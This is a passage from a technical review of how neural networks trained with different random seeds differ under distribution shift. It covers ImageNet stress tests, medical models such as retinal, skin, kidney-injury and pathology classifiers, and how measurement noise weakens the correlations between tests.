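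### What correlations over 50 models can rule out

D'Amour and colleagues also correlated the models' accuracies on different stress tests. In both ensembles, every 95% confidence interval contained zero.

Such an interval doesn't establish that the true correlation is zero. If the observed correlation over n models is exactly zero, the interval extends to about

± tanh(1.96 / √(n − 3)),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. That is ±0.28 for 50 models and ±0.36 for 30. An interval centred away from zero reaches further. For example, an observed correlation of 0.27 over 50 models has an interval from about −0.01 to 0.51, which still contains zero. These limits are for Pearson's coefficient. Spearman's are slightly wider, so the uncertainty about which one the researchers used makes little difference here.

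The six pairs formed by the four corruptions are more informative together than any one pair is alone. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.37, each would have about a 23% chance, with 50 models, of producing an interval that contains zero. The chance of all six doing so would be well under one in a thousand, treating the pairs as independent. If every true correlation were 0.2, all six intervals would contain zero about one time in seven. The ResNet-50 result is therefore strong evidence that the pairs are not all moderately correlated, but weak evidence against small correlations or against a moderate correlation in one particular pair.

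Noise from the finite size of the test set is a poor explanation for the low correlations involving pixelation. With 50,000 images, it can add at most about 0.2 points to the standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelation. But it could account for much of the 0.3-point standard deviation on brightness.

The choice of corruptions matters more, because the experiment included no pair of similar corruptions, such as motion blur and zoom blur. Of the four it used, only pixelation and contrast come from the same family, and they look nothing alike, since pixelation breaks the picture into blocks and contrast changes the difference between light and dark. The low correlations are therefore evidence only about dissimilar corruptions.

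On average, two ResNet-50s trained with different seeds gave different answers on 16% of the clean validation photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Some increase is unavoidable because models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree. ResNet-50's disagreement rate is about two thirds of its error rate on both sets, so the higher rate on ObjectNet is not by itself a sign that the models learned more different strategies for those images.

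### One thousand networks and five test sets

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for 100 passes through ImageNet with identical hyperparameters. He tested them on the ImageNet validation set, where their accuracy averaged 71.0%, and on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

For each test, Jordan subtracted the sampling noise from the variance in scores across seeds. The remainder estimates how much the scores would vary between seeds on an unlimited supply of similar images.

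| Test set | Noise-corrected standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Before the correction, the standard deviation on the validation set was 0.118 points, close to the clean figures from the other experiments. Real differences between models account for only about 8% of that variance. Picard remarked that computer-vision researchers widely consider a half-point gap on ImageNet significant, sometimes enough to justify a publication. By Jordan's estimate, a gap of that size between two seeds is almost entirely due to which photographs happen to be in the test set.

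The differences on the three shifted sets are real but modest. Jordan calculates that 50 runs will on average include two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point.

ImageNet-V2 is a useful comparison because models score lower on it than on the original, but their scores don't vary much more across seeds. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports 81.5% on the original validation set and 71.1% on V2 for ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. That is a drop of about ten points, while the corrected seed spread for ResNet-18 is less than a tenth of a point.

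Jordan connects the pattern with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who distinguish shifts that stay within the range of the training data from shifts that introduce new kinds of input. In a simple mathematical model without pretraining, they found that the second kind of shift can make a model's behaviour depend more on its starting weights. The variance between seeds is 13 times as high on ImageNet-Sketch, which goes outside the range of the training data, as on ImageNet-V2, which stays within it. This fits the theory, but results from five test sets could fit other theories too, and Jordan elsewhere describes the cause as unknown. The theory also predicts that pretraining should narrow the spread, but in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment the pretrained BiT varied more on ObjectNet than ResNet-50 did. That comparison is loose, because the two ensembles differ in much besides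 pretraining.

Of the ten pairs among the five test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch had the strongest correlation, with an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.14. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.43 based on 1,000 models. The other nine pairs all had an R² below 0.01, which means a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1.

Three of those nine were still statistically significant: ImageNet-R with the validation set, ImageNet-Sketch with the validation set, and ObjectNet with V2. In a sample of 1,000, any correlation beyond about 0.06 is significant, even if it is useless for choosing a model. ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet showed no detectable relation, with an R² of 0.001.

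These correlations are between raw scores, so noise pulls them towards zero. The effect is severe for any pair that includes the validation set, where nine tenths of the variance is noise. A low correlation there is therefore weak evidence about whether models with higher real ability on ordinary photographs also do better on the stress tests. Real ability differs substantially between seeds on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, so the lack of correlation between those two scores is better evidence that ability on one does not predict ability on the other.

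Jordan explains the exception by noting that both sets contain many sketch-like images, so a network that happens to have learned features suited to line drawings will do better on both. Jordan looked through the images to confirm the overlap but did not test the explanation directly. One test would be to split ImageNet-R by kind of rendition. If Jordan is right, scores on the drawings should correlate with ImageNet-Sketch scores more strongly than scores on the whole set do, and scores on the sculptures should hardly correlate with them at all.

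### How the two experiments fit together

The experiments agree on ObjectNet, where they overlap. D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 points for ResNet-50, and Jordan's corrected figure for ResNet-18 is 0.18. Network size therefore probably doesn't explain why the spreads differ so much elsewhere. The widest spread in Jordan's experiment, on sketches, is about a ninth of the spread on pixelated photographs. The largest figures for seed spread in image classification come from severe artificial damage, so they are not good grounds for expecting seeds to differ by ten points on new cameras or unusual viewpoints.

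Jordan's experiment measures correlations between test sets more precisely than D'Amour and colleagues' because it includes more models. With 50 models, D'Amour and colleagues would have had about a 77% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and with 30 models, little better than an even chance. With 1,000 models, Jordan could detect correlations a quarter as strong. But Jordan used only three clearly shifted test sets and no corrupted images, so the two experiments have hardly any pairs of test sets in common.

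Both sets of results fit the idea that models trained with different seeds keep their ranking between similar shifts and lose it between dissimilar ones. However, only one pair of test sets supports the claim about similar shifts, and the explanation for that result came after the result was known.

### The same corruptions on new photographs

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) presents a method for making classifiers more robust to corruption and tests it on ResNet-18 with eight random seeds. It reports each model's scores on clean ImageNet, on ImageNet-C, and on ImageNetV2-C, which applies corruptions to the photographs of ImageNet-V2. The table lists the seeds in order of ImageNet-C accuracy.

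| Seed | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.5 | 37.6 | 28.9 |
| 7 | 68.2 | 35.8 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 68.5 | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 35.1 | 26.5 |
| 6 | 68.2 | 35.0 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 34.9 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 34.2 | 25.8 |

Apart from one tie, the seeds rank in the same order on both corrupted sets. The Pearson correlation calculated from these figures is 0.99 with or without seed 8, which scores far above the rest. So a seed's advantage on corrupted images carries over almost perfectly to new photographs with similar corruption. Similarly, the BERT models kept their order on antonym scores when only the genre of the sentences changed.

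Clean accuracy does not reliably predict ImageNet-C scores among these eight models. The correlation is about 0.2 across all eight and −0.4 without seed 8, and with so few models neither figure differs meaningfully from zero.

The ImageNet-C scores range over 3.4 points across the eight seeds. All eight improved on the baseline model without the method, which scored 32.9%, but a single run could have shown a gain as small as 1.3 points or as large as 4.7. The researchers describe the variance between seeds as minimal, which is fair for clean accuracy but not for ImageNet-C.

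An ImageNet-C score of this kind is an average over corruptions, and it can be stable without measuring general robustness. If scores on the four corruptions in the ResNet-50 table are uncorrelated, pixelation accounts for more than 80% of the variance between seeds in their average, because pixelation scores vary much more than the others. The seed with the best average would then usually be the one with the best pixelation score.

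Breaking the scores down by corruption family would help, and researchers already do this for other purposes. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), for example, reports accuracy separately for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. But it compares vision transformers and ResNets with various designs and training sets, and those models differ much more than seeds do. Testing whether choosing a seed by its Gaussian blur score helps with motion blur requires the same breakdown for models that differ only in seed.

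### Transformers and other measures of robustness

There is less evidence on seed variation for vision transformers than for ResNets. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports results for three seeds of a fine-tuning method. For ViT-B, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.3 on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, and 0.6 on ObjectNet. For DeiT-B, a transformer with a different training recipe, it was 0.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.2 on ObjectNet.

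These figures are of the same order as Jordan's, but they include sampling noise, and each seed also selected a different set of 500 categories for fine-tuning. Three runs are also too few to estimate a correlation or to tell whether the two transformers really differ in which test varies most.

When training stops automatically, some of the apparent spread between seeds may come from differences in the stopping point. Many training programs stop once progress seems to have ended, and a new seed can change when that happens. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares three ways of training a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet: from random weights, from a pretrained network's weights, and from random weights while imitating only that network's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch of an image draws on the others. The structure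 of the attention was much the same whenever training stopped, but the finished model's robustness varied with the stopping point. If robustness to several shifts rises or falls together late in training, different stopping points would also raise the correlations between stress tests.

Certified robustness is a stricter standard, which a network meets on an input if one can prove that no change to the input below a given size alters the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that, across only ten seeds, the share of inputs with such a proof had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

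The researchers then checked whether a seed's certified robustness on one set of test data predicted its certified robustness on another. The correlation was 0.96 in one comparison and 0.46 in the other. Both are far above the 0.03 that Jordan found for ordinary accuracy on two halves of a test set, where the real differences between seeds were tiny. But with ten seeds, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.8, and the researchers conclude that they cannot rely on certified robustness to carry over between test sets.

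## Medical models tested on new cameras, patients and hospitals

Medical models meet distribution shifts in ordinary use, such as when a clinic buys a different camera or a model trained on data from three hospitals is used at a fourth. The medical experiments on seeds therefore test more realistic shifts than ImageNet-C, which includes heavily pixelated images that few users would ever give a classifier. The medical experiments are also much smaller, with 10 to 15 models each. If the observed correlation between two tests is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.63 with 10 models and from −0.51 to 0.51 with 15. Ensembles of this size can show that scores vary widely across seeds, but they can detect only a strong correlation between tests. Several of the experiments include only one shift, so they cannot measure a correlation between two shifted tests.

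### Retinal photographs from a new camera

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compares 10 models that detect the disease, all fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-pretrained image network and differing only in the fine-tuning seed. It tests them on photographs from familiar camera types and from a type absent from the training data.

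The score was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. However, the new-camera set had only 287 images and the ordinary set had 3,712, so chance alone would make scores on the smaller set about 3.6 times as noisy. The researchers tested whether this could explain the wider spread. If the true spreads were equal, a difference this large would turn up in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments (one-sided p = 0.007). For a sample of only 10 models, that is good evidence that scores vary more between seeds on the new camera.

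The models also differed in calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease. Models trained with different seeds had nearly identical calibration curves on the familiar cameras but different curves on the new camera.

AUC cannot reveal this kind of difference, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If one model gives every patient half the risk that another does, the two have the same AUC, but a clinic that refers everyone above a 20% risk will refer far fewer people with the first model. A developer who compared seeds by AUC on the new camera could therefore choose a model that ranks patients well there but leads the clinic to refer the wrong number of them.

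The experiment included only one unfamiliar camera, so it can't show whether a model that does well on one new camera will also do well on another. That would require photographs from at least two camera types left out of training.

### Accuracy by skin type

D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model that identifies skin conditions from clinical photographs. They again used 10 models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They stratified the stress test by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very pale) to VI (very dark).

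Accuracy within skin types varied more across seeds than overall accuracy did, most visibly for type II (437 images) and type IV (798 images). Some of this is unavoidable because each group is smaller than the whole test set. To find out how much, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the images, which kept the group sizes the same but removed any connection to skin type, and calculated how much accuracy in each shuffled group varied across the 10 models. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which accuracy varied at least as much in the shuffled group as in the real group of the same size.

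Only type IV had a low p-value, 0.03. Group size alone could plausibly explain the variation for the other skin types, including type II. Even the type IV result is weak evidence, because four independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or below about 11% of the time. The researchers treat these p-values as exploratory, which seems right.

The skin experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the retinal one that scores vary widely between seeds, although the two often appear together. It does suggest that a fairness check on a single training run can mislead. On this test set, some of the 10 models appear to have larger gaps between skin types than others, even though the training procedure was the same. Given the p-values, it is uncertain whether those gaps would persist in new patients.

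### The timing and number of lab tests

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, common among hospital patients. In 2019 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues published a model that uses a patient's electronic health record to predict the injury up to 48 hours ahead. The record includes physiological measurements, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail. It also includes information that reflects how the hospital works. A blood test at three in the morning may mean that a doctor was worried, and the number of tests ordered may reflect local routine. A model that relies on this information could fail at a hospital with different routines, or at the same hospital after a change in staffing.

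D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this model on records from hospitals for US veterans. They used three types of recurrent network (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM), with five seeds for each. A recurrent network reads a record step by step and carries a running summary forward. The main score was based on the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of injuries caught. On the ordinary test, all 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100.

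The stress tests altered the test patients' records. The first, "Shift", moved each record in time, so that events appeared to happen at a different time of day. The second, "Shift+Labs", made the same change and also removed some of the lab tests. Neither change affected how ill the patients were, so a model that relied only on physiology should have been largely unaffected by "Shift".

How much the scores changed depended on both the seed and the type of network. The researchers also took two networks of the same type with different seeds and counted how often the altered record switched a decision between "at risk" and "not at risk". The two networks differed in how many decisions switched and which patients were affected.

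This is the only medical experiment here with published scores for every seed on two altered versions of the test data, so one can directly calculate the correlation between scores on the two versions. Calculating it separately for each type of network keeps differences between types from distorting the result, as differences between the five BERT families could when their scores were pooled.

| Type of network | Seeds | Correlation between "Shift" and "Shift+Labs" |
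|---|---|---|
| SRU | 5 | 0.90 |
| UGRNN | 5 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | 5 | 0.88 |

With only five seeds, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.99. The three results agree, however, and combining them gives a correlation of roughly 0.92, with an interval from about 0.7 to 0.98. At face value, a seed that performs well under one change also performs well under the other.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the second test contains the first. Write X for a model's score after the time shift and Y for the further effect of removing lab tests. The table then gives the correlation between X and X + Y. Even if Y had nothing to do with X, that correlation would be

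r = 1 / √(1 + v),

where v is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X. A value of 0.9 requires only that v be about 0.23. In other words, the high correlations are just what one would expect if removing the lab tests affected the seeds at random, but by much less than the time shift did. A fairer comparison would be between a test that only moves the records in time and a test that only removes lab orders.

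### Genetic scores with interchangeable features

D'Amour and colleagues include one medical example with far more models, though these differ in their input features rather than their seeds. The models are polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so one can often replace another with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers usually group such variants into clusters and use one from each.

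The researchers used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of representatives from the clusters. One score used a standard rule to choose them. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test data, with the standard-rule score slightly ahead. On people whom the study classed as non-British, performance varied far more, and the standard-rule score did no better than the rest.

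Spearman's rank correlation between performance on the two test sets was 0.135. With 1,000 predictors, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.20, so the correlation is clearly above zero, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank. Knowing which predictor did best on British data would have been almost no help in choosing one for the other group.

Suppose genetic variant A affects eye pressure and variant B only tends to occur with it. In a population where the two nearly always occur together, developers can't tell from the data which one to use. If the two occur together less often in another population, a score built on B loses accuracy there, while a score built on A keeps it. Training a neural network may involve the same kind of choice among features that are interchangeable in the training data, with the seed determining which ones the network uses. This is harder to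 see in a neural network because its developer has no list of which features are interchangeable.

The correlation of 0.135 is between scores on an ordinary test and scores on one shifted test. It doesn't show whether predictors that do well in one new population also do well in a second. Splitting the non-British group further by ancestry might have addressed this.

### Tumour detection at a new hospital

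The closest thing to a direct test of two shifts in medicine comes from pathology. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains about 450,000 small square patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The slides come from patients with breast cancer that may have spread, with ten slides from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. A model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

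Hospitals stain tissue with dyes before examining it, and differences in the staining are the main source of variation between them. A model can therefore learn colours that indicate a tumour at some hospitals and not at others. Koh and colleagues divided the hospitals as follows:

- Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches. Another 33,560 patches from the same slides serve as the in-distribution test.
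- A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for validation, which here means deciding when to stop training and which settings to use.
- A fifth hospital supplies 85,054 patches for the final test. The researchers picked it because its patches looked the most distinctive.

They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, from scratch with 10 seeds. They also tried three methods meant to make a model less dependent on the hospital. CORAL discourages differences between hospitals in the statistics of the network's internal features. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) discourages features that would need a different final layer at each hospital. Group DRO concentrates training on the hospital with the highest loss. The table gives the average accuracy over the 10 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

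| Source of patches | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

With ordinary training, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.4 points at the test hospital, which implies a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of 10 seeds. With CORAL, the standard deviation was only 1.4 points at the validation hospital but 7.7 at the test hospital, so checking several seeds at the validation hospital would have given little warning of how much they would differ at the test hospital.

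These models are not equally good on the ordinary test, which makes the results harder to interpret. With ordinary training, the standard deviation on patches from the training hospitals is 5.2 points, which is not reliably different from 6.4 with only 10 seeds. One likely reason for this spread is that Koh and colleagues kept, for each seed, the version that did best at the validation hospital. That may be a poor point to stop training for accuracy at the training hospitals. The same rule helps explain why the scores at the validation hospital are so close together.

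Moving the patches from one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set raised average accuracy on the other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. But the standard deviation across seeds also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

Camelyon17 is not typical of the collection. Koh and colleagues report an average standard deviation across seeds of 2.6 points under a shift and 2.0 points without one, excluding two datasets whose shifted scores cover only small subgroups. They suggest that training on data from several sources and validating on another may have kept scores similar across seeds, and they ask when underspecification is a serious problem. Most of these datasets had only three runs, so the individual figures are rough, but they are evidence against a general rule that realistic shifts make scores differ widely between seeds.

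A wide seed spread also affects comparisons between training methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes adding it to the usual standard error. If SE is the standard error that comes from the finite test set, and δ_A and δ_B describe the variation between seeds for methods A and B, the corrected version is

SE²_corrected = SE² + δ_A² + δ_B².

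On Camelyon17, ordinary training beats CORAL by 10.8 points at the test hospital. If the 85,054 patches are treated as independent, the usual standard error of that difference is about 0.2 points, so a comparison of one run per method would look conclusive. Including the variation between seeds, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 7.7 points for the two methods, raises the standard error to about 10 points, so a gap of 10.8 between single runs could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 10 seeds per method reduces the standard error to about 3.2 points, which is enough to make the advantage of ordinary training convincing. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for 10 seeds from anyone who submits results on Camelyon17, compared with three for most of their other datasets.

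### Longer training and lower accuracy elsewhere

On many datasets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better under a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented this pattern over a wide range of models, although *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that it is often an artefact of pooling unlike examples. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, where models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from roughly 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the test hospital.

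Those models differed in architecture as well as in seed. If seed alone caused the spread, averaging each architecture over 10 training runs would have cut it to about a third. Miller and colleagues did average over 10 runs, and the results remained highly variable. Part of the 45-point range must therefore reflect lasting differences between architectures or training settings, so the range does not measure seed spread.

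Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022; expanded by Teney, Lin and colleagues in 2023) studied the effect of the seed more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started from the 10 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. For each network, they froze every layer except the last, then retrained the last layer from new random weights with 10 seeds and for 1 to 10 passes through the data, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

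The seed for the last layer had little effect, but the seed of the original network greatly affected results at the test hospital, even when accuracy at the training hospitals was similar. So most of the seed's influence was in the features the network had learned, not in how the last layer combined them. The BERT copies fine-tuned from a single checkpoint still varied widely on HANS, but their fine-tuning changed every layer, so a small initial difference could spread through the whole network.

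Within a single network, longer training of the last layer tended to raise accuracy at the training hospitals while lowering it at the test hospital. The range of in-distribution accuracy was narrow, and for some networks the trend is visible only on an enlarged plot. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers in parallel with an added penalty. If g_i and g_j are two of these layers and h is the network's internal description of an image, the penalty is the sum, over all images and all pairs, of

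∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h).

Each gradient ∇g shows which features the layer's strongest output is most sensitive to. The product is large when two layers depend on the same features, so the penalty pushes them towards different ones. Some of the resulting models were clearly better at the test hospital and clearly worse at the training hospitals. Accuracy at the test hospital first rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased, which suggests the model was fitting peculiarities of the three training hospitals beyond a certain point.

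Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, where a model that does better on the training objective does worse under the shift. The skin-lesion classifier that relies on surgeons' ink marks fails in the same way.

However, the inverse relation comes from the length of training, not the seed. When the researchers plotted only the models trained for 10 passes, across all the original seeds, the downward trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy at the training hospitals and widely different accuracy at the test hospital. That plot is a cleaner example of underspecification than the original benchmark scores, because the stopping rule no longer affects it and the models score similarly on the ordinary test. A negative correlation among seeds could therefore result from differences in when each run stopped. Runs that train longer will tend to have higher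 in-distribution scores and lower scores at the new hospital, whatever features their networks learned.

### Do seeds that do well at one new hospital do well at another?

Camelyon17-WILDS has two hospitals outside the training set, the fourth and fifth, so accuracy at one can be correlated with accuracy at the other across networks that differ only in seed. Koh and colleagues plot these pairs for their ordinary training runs but give no correlation coefficient, and later pathology papers do not seem to report one either. For a hospital with several equally good copies of a model and test images from elsewhere, the most important question is whether accuracy on those images predicts which copy will do best on its own. That question seems to have no published answer for this benchmark.

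Koh and colleagues got better results at the test hospital when they chose a model's stopping point and settings using data from the validation hospital rather than patches from the training hospitals. This is indirect evidence that scores at the validation hospital carry some useful information about performance at the test hospital. But a test that helps choose when to stop training may still be poor at distinguishing one seed from another.

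The comparison of the four training methods in the table suggests the opposite. CORAL and IRM had the highest averages at the validation hospital and the lowest at the test hospital. This is weak evidence, because the methods differ by at most 1.3 points at the validation hospital, which is within the uncertainty of averages over 10 seeds, and the pattern across methods may not hold across seeds.

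Calculating the missing coefficient from the existing 10 networks would provide little evidence, because a true correlation of 0.5 would reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time. The stopping rule also makes each network's score at the validation hospital the best of several attempts. This narrows the differences between seeds there and can hide a correlation that would appear if every network had trained for the same length of time.

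An adequate experiment would fix the length of training and use many more seeds, since detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 models. Repeating the experiment for each of the ten ways to split the five hospitals into three for training and two for testing would also show whether the correlation depends on how similar the two test hospitals are. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the one clearly correlated pair in Jordan's experiment, share many sketch-like images. Scores on two hospitals with similar stains might likewise be correlated, while scores on the fifth hospital, which was chosen for its unusual appearance, might correlate only weakly with scores on the others.

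## How much of the weak correlation is measurement noise

Measurement noise could explain the low correlations in the previous sections, since test scores are noisy and noise weakens correlations. Suppose that one copy of an image classifier really is the best of its ensemble on both blurred photographs and line drawings. If each test has only a few hundred images, luck can put that copy third on one test and ninth on the other, and the two sets of scores can look almost unrelated. The published correlations are therefore compatible with the view that a seed that is good under one shift is good under all of them.

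Luck affects the copies' scores even though they are all tested on the same images. Some copies classify a borderline image correctly and others don't, more or less at random. Over an unlimited supply of images, each copy would get its expected share of the borderline ones right. On a finite test, some copies get more than that share right, and the resulting differences in score are sampling noise. Researchers can estimate the size of this noise from the models' individual predictions. The estimates support the sceptical view that noise explains the weak correlation on some tests but not on others.

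### Sixty thousand networks and two halves of a test

Jordan checked whether a high-scoring seed stays ahead on new images from the same source. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a small nine-layer network, with 60,000 runs each at 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

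After short training, networks that scored higher on one half of the test set also tended to score higher on the other. After 64 passes through the training data, this correlation almost vanished. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some networks exceeded 95%, which means they made over 10% fewer errors than average. But the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, so a developer who retrained this network until the test score looked good would be selecting for luck.

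Jordan explains the result with a condition called independent errors. It holds if, over repeated training runs, whether a network gets one test image wrong gives no information about whether it gets another wrong. Let eᵢ be 1 if the network gets image i wrong and 0 otherwise. The condition is Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) = 0 for every two different images i and j, with the covariance taken over seeds.

For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one CIFAR-10 image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 36.2% × 60.7% = 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by two percentage points or more, and the images in those pairs look alike.

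If errors are independent, each image is like a biased coin that every network tosses once. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. The variance in test error across seeds is then

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 training passes, close to the observed 0.149. After four passes it gives 0.22, but the observed figure was 0.56, so most of the spread after short training reflects real differences between networks.

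### Estimating the real spread

The gap between the observed variance and the coin-toss variance is the basis of Jordan's estimator. The variance of a test score over seeds equals the sum of the covariances of all n² ordered pairs of images, divided by n². Of these pairs, n match an image with itself and contribute only the coin-toss variance. The remaining n(n − 1) match two different images. If errors on different images tend to rise and fall together from seed to seed, some networks really are better than others. Jordan proves that the expected covariance between two randomly chosen images is exactly the variance of the networks' true error rates, meaning their error rates on an unlimited supply of similar images. Leaving out the self-pairs and averaging the rest gives

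σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [ V − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

Here V is the observed variance of the test error across seeds, and the sum is the part of V that independent errors alone would produce. The factor n/(n − 1) adjusts for the number of pairs and has little effect on a large test. σ̂² is an unbiased estimate of the real variance. The proof assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the source of interest, but not that the errors are independent.

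Reliability is the real variance divided by the observed variance. The reliabilities in the table follow from Jordan's standard deviations, which are in percentage points. The last two rows come from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Model and test | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
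| CIFAR-10 network, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet validation | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base, paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large, paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

The size of the observed spread is a poor guide to how much of it is real. BERT-base varied over five times as much as the CIFAR-10 network did after 64 passes, and nearly all of that variation was also noise. The 15% of BERT-base seeds that scored best on the validation data beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 points. Trying several seeds does find better models with BERT-large, because its fine-tuning is unstable and accuracies can differ by more than 15 points.

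Training variation can also produce real differences in more recent language models' scores on an ordinary benchmark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test. The near-equality of seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is therefore specific to those training procedures, and each new procedure needs to be checked separately.

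### What noise does to a correlation

Write each model's score as its real ability plus noise. If the noise on test A is unrelated to the noise on test B, it adds nothing to the covariance between the scores, but it does widen the spread of each, so Pearson's correlation shrinks:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_A × R_B)

where R_A and R_B are the reliabilities of the two tests. Statisticians call this attenuation. The usual correction for it, as Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, explain, goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. The formula is exact for Pearson's coefficient and approximate for rank correlations, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes.

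Setting r_true to 1 gives the highest expected correlation between two tests. If one test is perfectly reliable, this limit is the square root of the other test's reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this limit to calculate how well any network could predict people's ratings of images, which are noisy.

Noise that two measurements share can inflate their correlation rather than weaken it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text in front of questions to language models. They compared a model's initial uncertainty about each question with the size of the resulting change in accuracy. The two were strongly correlated at first, but the correlation fell to 0.21 when the researchers calculated each quantity from a separate sample of answers.

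### Ordinary accuracy is too noisy to correlate with anything

For the ImageNet validation set, the square root of the reliability is 0.034/0.118, or about 0.29. Across these seeds, the expected correlation between validation accuracy and any stress-test score is therefore at most about 0.29, even if the seeds that are really better on ordinary photographs are also better everywhere else.

The limit is even lower when both tests are noisy. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images as the validation set, so its noise should have a standard deviation about √5 times as large, or 0.25 points. With a real spread of 0.071 points, the test's reliability is about 0.07. Even if real ability on the two sets were perfectly correlated, the scores would correlate at only √(0.08 × 0.07), or a little under 0.08. Jordan found a correlation below 0.1 for this pair, so the result is compatible with a perfect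 correlation in real ability.

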